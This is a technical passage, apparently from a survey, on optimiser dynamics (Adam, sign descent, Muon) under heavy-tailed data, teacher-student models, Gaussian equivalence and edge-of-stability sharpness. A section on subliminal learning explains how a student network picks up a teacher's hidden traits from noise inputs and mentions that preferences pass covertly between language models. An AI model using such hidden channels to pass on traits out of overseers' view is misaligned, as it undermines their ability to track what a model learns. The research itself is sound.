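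The next experiments used images with the same imbalance. Half of the modified MNIST set consisted of the ten digit classes, with about 5,000 images each. The other half had about 10,000 classes of five images each, made by copying digits and adding a barcode in one corner. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on the half with rare classes, while Adam made progress on both halves. On ordinary MNIST, both optimisers drove the loss to zero. A ResNet18 on ImageNet also trained about equally well with either optimiser when the classes were equally common, but not when the frequency of the kth most common class was proportional to 1/k.

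Their simplest example was a random dataset with unequal classes. They drew the inputs uniformly at random, drew the labels independently so that the kth most common class had a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, and trained a linear classifier. Gradient descent again learned rare classes more slowly than Adam, even though the data contained no language and the model had no hidden layers. These runs were full-batch, so the gap does not require mini-batch noise. In further tests, sign descent behaved much like Adam. Normalising the gradient's overall length helped less, which suggests that the direction of the update matters more than its size.

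Even when classes are imbalanced, gradient descent fits rare classes as fast as common ones if all the inputs are nearly perpendicular, because each example then trains independently of the others. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage. Their proof covers an extreme case in which every example of class k has the same input, a vector with a 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. With very small steps, gradient descent lowers the loss on a class of frequency πₖ as 1/(πₖt), whereas sign descent lowers it exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on πₖ. They note that this set-up favours sign descent because the inputs line up with the coordinate axes of the weights; later criticism centred on that alignment.

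### The linear bigram model

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) derives exact predictions from the word-frequency explanation. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. The paper's version encodes each token as a one-hot vector of length d, the vocabulary size, and multiplies it by a d × d matrix W. Under squared error, row i of the optimal W gives how often each token follows token i.

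Each input contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the product of two different entries is always zero. The average square of entry k is the share of examples in which token k is the current token. The input covariance is therefore diagonal, with the token frequencies π₁, …, π_d on the diagonal, and it is also the Hessian for each column of W. The eigenvalues of the full Hessian are these frequencies, each repeated d times, so the loss has low curvature in the directions corresponding to rare tokens.

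Kunstner and Bach assume that πₖ falls as k^(−α), and that the frequencies of the tokens following any given token, once sorted, fall with the same exponent. The initial loss then divides among current tokens in proportion to their frequencies, so a = b = α in the notation used for power-law spectra above. The earlier formula for the loss holds only for b > 1, which excludes Zipf's law (α = 1). When α is 1 or less, no fixed number of steps is enough to reduce the excess loss, the part above the minimum, to a given fraction ε of its starting value as the vocabulary grows. Kunstner and Bach therefore calculated how many steps each optimiser needs to reach that fraction. The table omits constants and slowly varying factors, and assumes a large vocabulary and small ε.

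| Exponent α | Steps for gradient descent | Steps for sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | d^α log(1/ε) | (1/ε)^(1/(2−4α)) |
| ½ | d^(1/2) log(1/ε) | d^((1−ε)/2) |
| Between ½ and 1 | d^α log(1/ε) | √(d/ε) |
| 1 (Zipf's law) | d^(1−ε) | √(d/ε) |
| Above 1 | (1/ε)^(α/(α−1)) | √(d/ε) |

The unusual d^(1−ε) comes from a sum of logarithms. At a learning rate of 1/π₁, gradient descent has learned the tokens up to rank 2t or so after t steps. With Zipf frequencies, the remaining tokens hold a share of about

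(ln d − ln 2t)/ln d

of the initial excess loss, and setting this equal to ε gives 2t = d^(1−ε). For d = 32,000, removing each further tenth of the excess loss multiplies the number of steps by about 2.8.

To reach ε = 0.1 with this vocabulary, gradient descent needs about 32,000^0.9 ≈ 11,000 steps, while √d is about 180. Including the constants narrows the gap. Summing the exact series for gradient descent gives about 3,700 steps, and the full formula for sign descent,

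½√(d(1/ε − 1)/ζ(2α)), where ζ(2α) = Σ k^(−2α),

gives about 210. Sign descent is then about 18 times faster, rather than 60. At ε = ½ both counts grow as √d, so its better scaling appears only when the target error is lower than that.

### Why light tails reverse the ranking

Sign descent's dependence on d has nothing to do with rare current tokens, since every row of W trains at the same speed. It comes from the number of entries in each row. To reach the largest entry, which is about π₁, in T steps, the learning rate has to be at least about π₁/T. Most other entries reach their targets much earlier and then bounce back and forth with an error of about η/2. The d entries of a row therefore add up to a squared error of

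d η²/4 = d π₁²/(4T²),

compared with π₁²ζ(2α) at the start when α is above ½. Setting the ratio equal to ε and solving for T gives essentially the formula above.

A lighter tail makes the problem much easier for gradient descent, but it does not remove these oscillations. With α = 2, gradient descent reaches ε = 0.1 in about 15 steps for any large vocabulary, while sign descent needs about 260 steps for 32,000 tokens. Sign descent scales better with vocabulary size when α is 1 or less, and gradient descent does when α is above 1. Sign descent uses the best constant learning rate for each number of steps in this comparison. A learning rate that shrinks during training would reduce the oscillations, so gradient descent's better scaling above α = 1 is partly due to keeping sign descent's learning rate constant.

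Kunstner and Bach checked the theory on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, with vocabularies of 1,000, 3,612, 10,000 and 31,622 tokens. They measured the frequencies and calculated the loss after any number of steps without running the training. With one constant fitted to each curve, the required number of steps closely followed d^(1−ε) and √d as the vocabulary grew. This is good evidence that real word frequencies are close enough to the assumed power laws for the predictions to hold. But the test used a linear bigram model trained on the whole dataset with squared error, whereas language models train with cross-entropy on mini-batches.

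### Adding gradient noise

When mini-batch noise is large, the average update in sign descent is proportional to the gradient divided by the size of the noise, rather than fixed in size. Suppose one entry of the gradient has mean μ and noise of standard deviation σ, with σ much larger than μ. Its sign is then positive only slightly more or less often than negative, and the average sign is about 0.8μ/σ.

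In *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed sign descent for linear regression on power-law inputs with noisy labels. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the mean gradient is proportional to λ and the noise to √λ, so the average step of sign descent is proportional to √λ. With a = 2, the hundredth direction trains 100 times more slowly than the first under sign descent, compared with 10,000 times more slowly under ordinary stochastic gradient descent. However, the errors that noise adds to the weights take longer to fade under sign descent.

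The targets determine which effect matters more. When the shares of the initial loss fall at least as fast as the eigenvalues (b ≥ a), both optimisers have the same best exponent for how error falls with the amount of data D. When more of the loss lies in low-variance directions, sign descent does better. For b between a/2 and a, error falls as D^(−(b−1)/b) under sign descent and as D^(−(b−1)/a) under stochastic gradient descent. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponents are 0.33 and 0.25, so a tenfold reduction in error takes 1,000 times as much data under sign descent and 10,000 times under stochastic gradient descent.

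A random linear teacher gives b = a, where this advantage disappears. Researchers who compared the two optimisers only on data from such a teacher would find the same exponent for both, but a difference in how large a batch each can use without needing more data. When b = a, that batch size does not grow with D under stochastic gradient descent, but grows as √D under sign descent. Ignoring constants, a million examples would take about a million steps with stochastic gradient descent and a thousand with sign descent.

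These results mean that the ranking of optimisers can change with the batch size and the teacher even when the spectrum stays the same. They are consistent with the full-batch experiments of 2024, in which sign descent helped without any noise.

### Muon and the choice of coordinates

Sign descent treats each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the choice of coordinates. Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, avoids this by acting on each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients, writes the result as USVᵀ, and sets all non-zero singular values in S to 1, so the update is −ηUVᵀ. Rotating the inputs or outputs rotates the update in the same way.

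*Phases of Muon* (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and sign descent on a linear teacher-student task whose covariance had a power-law spectrum on the output side and a flat one on the input side. With large batches, Muon's average step along a direction with eigenvalue λ is proportional to √λ in any coordinate system. The same is true of sign descent when the principal axes of the data coincide with the coordinate axes. After a random rotation, sign descent again trains each direction at a rate proportional to λ. The bigram model gives every token its own axis, so it is the best case for sign descent.

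Even so, Muon is not always faster than sign descent. On data with a flat spectrum, the two tuned optimisers converge at rates within a factor of two of each other. On power-law data with random axes, the comparison used constant learning rates that led both to the same final error, and measured how long each took to get near it. For a random teacher, Muon is faster when a is above 2. When a is between 1 and 2, as it is for CIFAR-10 images, sign descent reaches rough targets sooner and Muon reaches precise ones sooner. Muon's updates add noise along the many low-variance directions, which limits its learning rate, and this outweighs the benefit of its faster learning until the target error is small. Small batches weaken Muon further. Without momentum and with a above 1, Muon with a batch of B examples learns only about the first B directions at the √λ speed.

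Other teams vary the frequencies of facts instead of the covariance of inputs. In an associative memory task, a matrix stores pairs of queries and answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, divided these facts into groups whose frequencies fell as i^(−β), with β > 1, and randomised some of the answers. Apart from logarithmic factors, the excess loss after T steps was at least of order T^(−(1−1/β)) under gradient descent and at most of order T^(−2) under Muon. At these rates, with β = 2, halving the excess loss would take about four times as many steps with gradient descent and 1.4 times as many with Muon. The proof assumes full-batch updates without momentum, weights that start at zero, and perpendicular vectors for the queries and answers.

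Li and colleagues also simulated 100 facts in ten frequency groups. Ordinary sign descent failed to learn the rare facts and oscillated at a high loss. When the team first rotated the gradient so that each fact had its own axis, sign descent followed nearly the same path as Muon at twice the learning rate. This comparison isolates the effect of the alignment, which the 2024 proof had assumed. It also shows that sign descent handles rare items well only in suitable coordinates, which a real network does not provide in advance.

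Their imbalanced MNIST experiment is weaker evidence. A small ReLU network learned rare digits better with Muon than with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but every optimiser used the same learning rate, 0.005. Optimisers differ greatly in how far they move the weights at a given learning rate, so the result may reflect that setting more than the merits of the optimisers. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) also reports that Muon learns common and rare facts more evenly and produces trained weights with a flatter singular value spectrum.

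Li and colleagues' mathematical results require an exponent above 1, as does the associative memory task in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026), although Zipf's law, which motivates that condition, has an exponent of 1. In the bigram model, lowering the exponent from just above 1 to exactly 1 makes gradient descent depend on the vocabulary size. Results for exponents above 1 may therefore not cover the difficulty that made word frequencies interesting.

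### Different training curves, the same data scaling

Optimisers can also produce very different training curves yet benefit equally from more data. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* shows this with the 128-class task described above, which imitates the last layer of a language model. The teacher is a random matrix that gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score. The student is a matrix of the same size, trained with cross-entropy loss in one pass over the data.

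Because more confident predictions keep lowering the cross-entropy, the student's weights keep growing. Write R for their overall length. If the student points in the teacher's direction, its loss is about C/R, because only inputs near a boundary between classes still contribute. Gradient descent then increases R at a rate proportional to the slope of this loss, C/R². Solving

dR/dt = C/R²

gives R ∝ t^(1/3), and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). In the experiments, stochastic gradient descent had an exponent of 0.34 for the loss and 0.33 for R. Under Adam, R grew faster, with an exponent of 0.44, but the loss curves bent and no single exponent described them.

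To explain the bend, the team split the loss into two parts. The radial loss is the loss the student would have if it kept its current length R but pointed exactly in the teacher's direction. The tangential loss is the rest, which comes from pointing in a slightly wrong direction. Mini-batch noise keeps pushing the student away from the teacher's direction, so the tangential loss never quite disappears. Each part fell as a power of the number of steps.

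| Optimiser | Exponent of radial loss | Exponent of tangential loss | Exponent of tuned loss against data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.341 |
| Adam | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.341 |

Adam lowers the radial loss quickly but hardly lowers the tangential loss, so its total loss falls fast at first and then slows down. Under both Adam and stochastic gradient descent, raising the learning rate lowers the radial loss and raises the tangential loss, and the best learning rate balances the two. For stochastic gradient descent, the best learning rate stays the same as D grows, because both parts of the loss fall at nearly the same rate. For Adam, it falls roughly as D^(−1/4).

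The last column of the table follows from this balance. Let q describe how strongly an optimiser enlarges its updates as R grows, with q = 0 for stochastic gradient descent. At a fixed batch size, and ignoring the effect of each part on the other, the theory gives

radial loss ∝ (ηD)^(−1/(3−q)),

tangential loss ∝ η^(2/(3−q)) D^(−(1−q)/(3−q)).

The two balance when η ∝ D^(−q/3). Substituting this into either formula gives a loss proportional to D^(−1/3), independent of q. The formulas also imply that twice the radial exponent plus the tangential exponent equals 1. The measured sums are 1.03 for stochastic gradient descent and 1.04 for Adam.

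The team tested five more optimisers, including Muon and sign descent, and all came close to this sum. Six of the seven had data exponents within 2.5% of one third. Sign descent reached one third only when the team also chose the best batch size for each amount of data. Learning-rate schedules such as a gradual decay to zero lowered the loss by 30–60% but left the exponent near one third, as long as the peak learning rate stayed within a fixed multiple of the best constant rate.

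This appears to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who found a better data exponent for sign descent on some tasks, but the two models have different bottlenecks. In the regression model, error persists because there are always more low-variance directions to learn. In the classification model, the student has only 32 input directions, and the loss persists because some inputs lie close to a boundary. How optimisers rank on either model therefore depends on which of these difficulties the designer built in.

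### What carries over to language models

Some predictions hold in larger models. The lag on rare tokens in GPT2-Small matches the synthetic examples. Wang and colleagues found that their formula for sign-based optimisers described the effect of batch size on language-model training better than the formula for stochastic gradient descent did. Li and colleagues trained a language model of about 100 million weights on different amounts of text, tuning the learning rate each time. As the amount of text grew, the loss fell faster under Muon than under stochastic gradient descent, as their theory predicts. But the large advantage in the theory is over gradient descent, which is not the relevant baseline for Muon in practice.

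The differences are much smaller when Muon is compared with AdamW. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) compares them on six collections of mathematics, code and Wikipedia text, using models with 14 million weights. Muon's loss was between 0.4% and 2.4% lower on all six. Muon also did better in the synthetic results on rare facts, but a speed-up calculated for a memory task can't be used to estimate the size of the improvement on real text.

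Exponents from the one-third model also match those of language models only in some cases. Its data exponent lies within the range of 0.28 to 0.37 estimated for the Chinchilla language models. Muon's best learning rate grew with batch size to the power 0.57 in the toy model and 0.56 in language-model training. As data increased, however, Adam's best learning rate fell with an exponent of about 0.25 in the toy model and 0.32 in language models. Over a thousandfold increase in data, extrapolating with the toy model's exponent would give a learning rate about 1.6 times too high, even if the starting rate were right.

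Faster progress in weak directions may also help less on real text than on data from a noiseless teacher. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) tested this in a language model with 64 million weights by moving the weights along individual singular directions of a batch's gradient. Steps along the weakest directions greatly reduced the loss on that batch but reduced it far less on other batches. In a noiseless teacher-student task, all the gradient's directions come from a rule that also holds for new examples. In the language model, much of the weak end of the spectrum reflected the particular examples in the batch, so an optimiser that amplifies it can improve training loss more than loss on new text.

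## Networks trained on images as sources of labels and inputs

None of the teachers described so far were trained on real data. Two designs, both called "generative", can add information from real data. In one, a trained network labels random noise, so only the labelling rule comes from real data. In the other, a network generates the inputs, which gives them some of the structure of images.

### A trained network that labels noise

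Kalra and colleagues used the first design. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, reaching 76.9% test accuracy. They then drew 5,000 inputs from N(0, I) and used the network's ten outputs for each input as the targets. They call the result a generative image dataset, although its inputs are random noise.

The noise entries have the same mean and variance as the image pixels, because Kalra and colleagues standardise their images to mean 0 and variance 1. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, whereas neighbouring noise entries are unrelated. This difference affects the teacher from the first layer on. For example, a filter that adds up the nine entries of a 3 × 3 patch and divides by 3 outputs 3z in a smooth region where every entry equals z, but on noise its output has a standard deviation of only 1. A teacher tuned to smooth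 patterns therefore gets a much weaker version of the signals it learned to use.

The teacher's labels for noise inputs show how it behaves far from its training data. Noise has no true class, so the teacher's 76.9% accuracy on photographs does not indicate the quality of these labels.

Researchers could isolate the effect of a teacher's training by comparing the teacher with a network of the same architecture and random weights. Kalra and colleagues found similar patterns of sharpness with their random-teacher and trained-teacher datasets, but these datasets do not allow this comparison because the teachers also differed in architecture. The random teachers were fully connected, and each student had the same depth and width as its teacher. The trained teacher was convolutional, but its students were fully connected, so they could not simply copy its weights.

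### Learning digits from noise

A more direct test is to train a student on a teacher's outputs for noise and then show it real images. Cloud and colleagues did this with MNIST in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) summarises the experiment. The teacher has 13 outputs. It learns to classify digits with ten of them, while the other three, called auxiliary outputs, get no training signal. These still change because all 13 outputs share the same hidden layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match only the auxiliary outputs on noise. It never sees a label or trains its digit outputs, but it classifies over 50% of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. This effect is known as subliminal learning.

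Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment from 100 random starts, using noise images with uniformly distributed pixels. The students' accuracy averaged 55.28% and ranged from 26% to 76% across runs. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, used wider hidden layers and obtained 54.3%. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a network with a single hidden layer reached 75.16%, but accuracy fell to 9.52% when the student started from different weights than the teacher.

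Further experiments changed only part of the student.

| Change to the student | Accuracy with the change | Accuracy without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All starting weights differ from the teacher's | 9.5% | 75.2% | Li, Ying and colleagues |
| Only the auxiliary output weights train | 8.4% | 75.2% | Li, Ying and colleagues |
| Only the hidden layer trains | 73.1% | 75.2% | Li, Ying and colleagues |
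| First layer frozen | 15.2% | 42.3% | Chauhan and Shah |
| Output layer frozen | 38.2% | 42.3% | Chauhan and Shah |
| All output weights redrawn | 9.3% | 64.3% | Chauhan and Shah |
| Only the auxiliary output weights redrawn | 38.0% | 64.3% | Chauhan and Shah |

The student evidently learns in its hidden layers and uses output weights it shares with the teacher. Small differences in the table are not worth interpreting, because Chauhan and Shah's unmodified students averaged 42.3% in one set of five runs and 64.3% in another. They attribute this gap to different random seeds, but it is much larger than the spread within either set.

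### Why shared starting weights help

A short calculation shows how noise can carry information about digits. Suppose that both networks start at θ₀ and that the teacher takes one small step down the digit loss, changing its weights by

δ = −ε∇L_digit(θ₀).

For a given noise input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the auxiliary outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about Jδ. A student at θ₀ that reduces the squared difference from the teacher's outputs takes the step ηJᵀJδ. To first order, this changes the student's own digit loss by

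∇L_digit(θ₀)ᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = −(η/ε)‖Jδ‖².

This is never positive, whatever the input, so the student's digit loss falls unless the teacher's step left the auxiliary outputs unchanged. The square appears because both networks have the same J. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference between the two networks' auxiliary outputs comes from their unrelated starting points, and correcting it has no systematic effect on the digit loss.

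Li, Ying and colleagues derive a version of this formula that separates the hidden layers from the output weights. It implies that three auxiliary outputs can pass on at most three directions of change per input. In their experiments, accuracy rose steeply as they increased the number of auxiliary outputs from one to about ten, then levelled off at around 83%. Noise also worked better than real MNIST images as the student's input. They attribute this to noise varying in every direction, whereas digits vary in relatively few and so leave much of the teacher's change undetected.

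The calculation covers one step by each network, but Kitkana and Arora's students took about 300. At each step, they compared the gradient that the student followed with the gradient of its digit loss. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps and averaged only 0.0075. In a network with about 270,000 weights, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of around 0.002, so the overlap is weak but larger than chance. They also tested the effect of removing the component of any step that would have lowered the digit loss. The student still matched the auxiliary outputs equally well, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.14%. The test is a little lopsided because they left in place any component that raised the digit loss, but it is still good evidence that the small overlap accounts for the learning.

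The teacher also has to stay fairly close to its starting weights. When Chauhan and Shah raised its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01, the teacher's accuracy fell only from 96.2% to 94.8%, while the student's dropped from 49.9% to 10.4%. By their estimate, the auxiliary outputs still contained about as much information about the digits as before, 1.8 bits, but the student could no longer use it.

Chauhan and Shah conclude that transfer depends on how similar the two networks' hidden layers are. When they moved the teacher's starting weights gradually away from the student's, student accuracy fell along with a standard similarity score, with a correlation of 0.98. But both were bound to fall as the weights moved apart. The relationship between score and accuracy also differed between experiments, so this kind of similarity cannot be all that matters. Accuracy was still halfway to its maximum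 at a score of about 0.85 when the starting weights differed, but had fallen to chance at 0.89 in the learning-rate experiment.

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found that transfer on MNIST depends on whether the two networks have compatible output weights, and does not require closely matched starting weights. This is consistent with the 9.52% result, because there the hidden and output weights all differed at once. It also fits Chauhan and Shah's finding that redrawing only the output weights stops the transfer. If two networks have the same output weights, a student that matches enough of the teacher's auxiliary outputs must develop similar hidden activity, and its digit output weights can then map that activity to the correct digits.

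Language models may work differently. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences pass between language models with different starting weights, though usually more weakly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect in language models to a constant shift in their internal activity. But on MNIST, students in which only such constant terms could be trained stayed near 10% accuracy.

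These experiments do not settle how much Kalra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 students learn about photographs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes treating the teacher as essentially a random network when it generates data unrelated to its training, which would explain why only a student with similar weights can use the data. The CIFAR-10 students did not have weights similar to their teacher's, but they trained on all ten class outputs, which are the classifier itself, rather than on three auxiliary outputs. Testing them on CIFAR-10 images would show how much of the classifier they had learned.

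### The same labelling rule on photographs and noise

A trained teacher can also help isolate the effect of the inputs, since it can label any input. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, used it to label an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 images and Gaussian noise, and trained a second ResNet-18 on the mixture. On new images, this student became about as accurate as a network trained directly on CIFAR-10. On new noise inputs, it learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave a similar result. The difference between images and noise was smaller for MNIST, where the teacher and student were small two-layer networks.

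Shi and colleagues also built a model in which they could prove that input structure matters. Each input is a sum of patterns drawn from a larger set, and the label depends only on how many of the relevant patterns are present. Their simulation used 100 patterns, five of them relevant, and the label was set by whether the number of relevant patterns present was odd or even.

In the structured version, each relevant pattern is more common in one class than the other, so the first gradient step moves the weights towards the sum of the relevant patterns. A classifier trained on the hidden units scored about 52% after this step and nearly 100% after a second step, which reduced the weight on irrelevant patterns.

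To remove the structure, Shi and colleagues made every pattern present independently with probability ½. They kept the same labelling rule, but the presence or absence of any single pattern now gave no information about the label, and the network did no better than chance. They also proved that, as the number of relevant patterns grows, every efficient algorithm that uses only averages over the data, including mini-batch gradient descent, fails in the same way.

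The proof is stronger evidence than the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the teacher's rule may itself be harder to learn on noise. Training pushed the teacher to separate photographs into clear groups, with few near a class boundary, but did not push it to do the same for noise. If many noise inputs lie close to a boundary, a student that copies the teacher almost perfectly will still get many of their labels wrong. The experiment shows that the same function can be easy to learn on photographs and hard to learn on noise, but not how much of the difference comes from the shape of the input distribution and how much from the position of the class boundaries within it.

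### The hidden manifold model

The second generative design makes structured inputs from a small number of hidden coordinates. The hidden manifold model of Goldt and colleagues imitates the low dimension of real image sets, about 35 for CIFAR-10 in a space of 3,072, in three steps:

1. Choose D feature vectors, each with N entries, and stack them in a matrix F.
2. For each example, draw D independent Gaussian numbers. These are its hidden coordinates, and they form one row of a matrix C.
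3. Compute the inputs as X = f(CF/√D), where f is a nonlinear function applied to every entry.

Without f, the inputs would lie on a flat D-dimensional surface in N dimensions. The nonlinear function folds that surface. A two-layer teacher with random weights then computes each label from the hidden coordinates, not from the input:

y = Σₘ ṽₘ g(w̃ₘ·c/√D),

where c is the example's row of C. The student sees only x, so it has to work out the relevant parts of c from the pixels.

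Step 3 is the same calculation that a single-layer generator network performs. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns to turn random noise into images that resemble a real collection. Researchers can take F from a trained generator, so that the features come from real images. If they draw F at random, nothing in the dataset comes from real data except perhaps the choice of D.

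A random F also gives the inputs a different spectrum from that of photographs. Suppose N = 3,072, D = 35 and f is the sign function, which outputs 1 or −1. The input covariance then has 35 eigenvalues of about 56, while the other 3,037 average about 0.36, so the spectrum is a step rather than a power law. Low dimension does not by itself produce a power-law spectrum, and a researcher who wants both has to build the power law into F.

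### Gaussian equivalence

The overlap equations for teachers and students rely on the numbers that reach the hidden units being jointly Gaussian. They always are when the inputs are Gaussian, but not necessarily when the inputs are folded. With folded inputs, student unit k receives λₖ = wₖ·x/√N and teacher unit m receives νₘ = w̃ₘ·c/√D. Goldt and colleagues showed that these numbers become jointly Gaussian as N and D grow in proportion, although the inputs themselves do not. They call this the Gaussian equivalence property.

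The function f enters only through three averages over a standard Gaussian number u:

a = ⟨f(u)⟩, b = ⟨u f(u)⟩, s = ⟨f(u)²⟩.

Write uᵢ for the ith entry of CF/√D, so that the input entry is xᵢ = f(uᵢ). The means and covariances of all the λₖ and νₘ are the same as if each xᵢ were

a + b uᵢ + √(s − a² − b²) zᵢ,

where the zᵢ are independent Gaussian noise. In other words, the student might as well be looking at a linear function of the hidden coordinates with noise added. For the sign function, the linear part makes up 64% of each entry's variance. For ReLU it makes up 73%, the same share as for a random ReLU teacher, because the calculation is the same.

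The property depends on a balance condition. In its simplest form, it requires that for every student unit and every feature r, the sum

(1/√N) Σᵢ wᵢ Fᵢᵣ

stays of order 1 as N grows, where Fᵢᵣ is entry i of feature r. A sum of N terms with random signs is typically of order √N, so the condition holds when the student's weights are unrelated to the features. The full condition says the same about products of several units' weights with several features. Goldt and colleagues also assume that no individual weight is much larger than the rest, and that the correlation between two entries uᵢ and uⱼ is at most of order 1/√D.

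Without such limits, λₖ can be far from Gaussian. If one weight dominates, for example, λₖ is essentially a copy of a single pixel, which takes only two values with the sign function. Real images fit the assumption about correlations poorly, because neighbouring pixels are often nearly equal and so have correlations well above 1/√35 ≈ 0.17. The theory also takes D to infinity, and 35 is not very large.

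When the conditions hold, the covariances of the λₖ and νₘ serve as the overlaps, so similar equations can describe the one-pass training of a two-layer network. As with power-law inputs, more equations are needed than for a flat spectrum, because they must describe how each overlap is distributed over the principal directions of the features.

Goldt and colleagues found that hidden units specialise on this data, as they do in the ordinary teacher-student task. The final error increases with D and hardly depends on the learning rate. The equivalence suggests that, with many hidden coordinates, much of the error comes from information that the student cannot extract from the input, whatever the learning rate. For the sign function and a random F, the best linear estimate of a hidden coordinate from the pixels leaves less than 1% of its variance unexplained when D = 35 and N = 3,072, but about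 52% when D = N.

### Predicting learning on real images

To test the model, Goldt and colleagues compared two-layer networks trained on data it generated with networks trained on real image sets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On both kinds of data, the networks learned simple functions before more complex ones. They also compared how networks memorise some examples early in training, and concluded that the model captures one-pass training of two-layer networks on these image sets rather faithfully. The order of learning is fairly weak evidence for the hidden manifold itself, because a student trained on ordinary Gaussian inputs also learns what the teacher's units have in common before it learns how they differ.

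Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, made numerical predictions of training and test error. In their model, the teacher computes the label from one set of features of the input, u, and the student trains a single layer of weights on a different set, v. Either set can come from a trained network. The model replaces u and v with Gaussian vectors that have the same covariances, including the covariances between u and v. For convex losses, Loureiro and colleagues proved formulas for both errors at any ratio of examples to features.

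For squared error, the test error is

ρ + q − 2m,

where ρ is the variance of the teacher's output, q is the variance of the student's output and m is the covariance between them. This is just the average of (teacher − student)² written out. The hard part of the theorem is finding q and m for weights that were fitted to a finite sample.

In one test, a trained GAN generated the inputs, and the features of both teacher and student came from a network trained on real images. This setup is closer to photographs than any other design in this group, but the GAN can still generate unlimited new inputs, so researchers can estimate the covariances as accurately as they like. The Gaussian formulas predicted the learning curves, which show how the errors change with the number of examples.

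The second test used real MNIST digits, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The student was ridge regression, a linear fit with squared error and a penalty on large weights. The formulas matched its learning curves for raw pixels, random nonlinear features and a fixed set of wavelet-based features. Loureiro and colleagues estimated the feature covariance from the whole dataset and calculated the other quantities directly from its labels. Given these measurements from the full dataset, the theory predicts how quickly a student learns as its sample grows, but it does not explain why images have those covariances.

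Loureiro and colleagues show cases in which the model's learning curves differ from the real ones, and they claim direct agreement with real data only for ridge regression. The model is best suited to squared error, which for any fixed linear student depends only on means and covariances. Other error measures depend on the whole distribution of the student's outputs. Gaussian inputs can replace image features even under the hinge loss when labels are random, but real labels are related to clusters of similar images, so this result may not extend to them.

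The Gaussian approximation is least reliable for easy tasks, where the classes form well-separated clusters. Suppose a student's output is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. It misclassifies 15.9% of examples. The classification version of Loureiro and colleagues' model instead treats the output as a single Gaussian variable and the label as the sign of another. With the same correlation between output and label, it predicts an error of 15.3%. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the student misclassifies only 2.3% of examples and its output has a correlation of 0.89 with the label. No choice of covariances in the Gaussian model can reproduce this student, because the correlation in that model cannot exceed √(2/π), or about 0.80.

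Like the results on random labels, the formulas describe the minimum of the loss for a single layer on fixed features, not the course of training. The overlap equations for the hidden manifold model describe how the hidden units change during training, but only for two-layer networks trained on new examples at every step.

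## Sharpness under the four designs and on real images

At the edge of stability, the sharpness of two-layer linear networks settled into short, regular cycles when they were trained on the random dataset, but varied over a continuous range of values when they were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Kalra and colleagues used their synthetic datasets to look for the cause of this difference, starting with a dataset so small that two equations describe training on it exactly.

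### One example and two numbers

The smallest dataset is one input x with one target y > 0. The student is a two-layer linear network,

f = vᵀUx/√n_eff,

where U and v hold the weights of the two layers. The effective width n_eff depends on the number of hidden units and on how the weights are scaled. Kalra and colleagues call this the UV model. Its loss is ½Δf², where Δf = f − y is the error.

However many weights the network has, its training depends on only two numbers, Δf and λ. Here λ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. One step of gradient descent gives

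Δfₜ₊₁ = Δfₜ (1 − ηλₜ + (η²‖x‖²/n_eff) Δfₜ(Δfₜ + y)),

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (η‖x‖²/n_eff) (ηλₜΔfₜ² − 4Δfₜ(Δfₜ + y)).

A network with one hidden unit and x = 1 shows where the equations come from. It has two weights, u and v, so the output is uv and λ = u² + v². A gradient step changes the weights to u − ηΔf·v and v − ηΔf·u. Multiplying the new weights together gives the first equation, and adding their squares gives the second.

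When the error is very small, the first equation multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, as for a parabola of curvature λ. At zero loss, λ equals the sharpness because the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue. Away from zero loss the two differ, but Kalra and colleagues checked that they mostly follow the same trends.

The second equation also explains why sharpness can fall early in training and rise later. While the output lies between 0 and y, the term −4Δf(Δf + y) is positive, so λ rises at every step. The output can only grow if the weights grow, and λ grows with them. If the output starts with the wrong sign, training must first shrink it to zero, which shrinks the weights and λ.

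For very small learning rates, the two equations keep λ² − 4‖x‖²f²/n_eff constant, so the change in λ is easy to calculate. With ‖x‖ = 1, y = 2, n_eff = 1, an initial output of −1 and an initial λ of 2.5, the constant is 2.25. λ therefore falls to 1.5 as the output reaches zero, then rises to about 4.27 as the output reaches 2.

### The zero-loss line and the saddle

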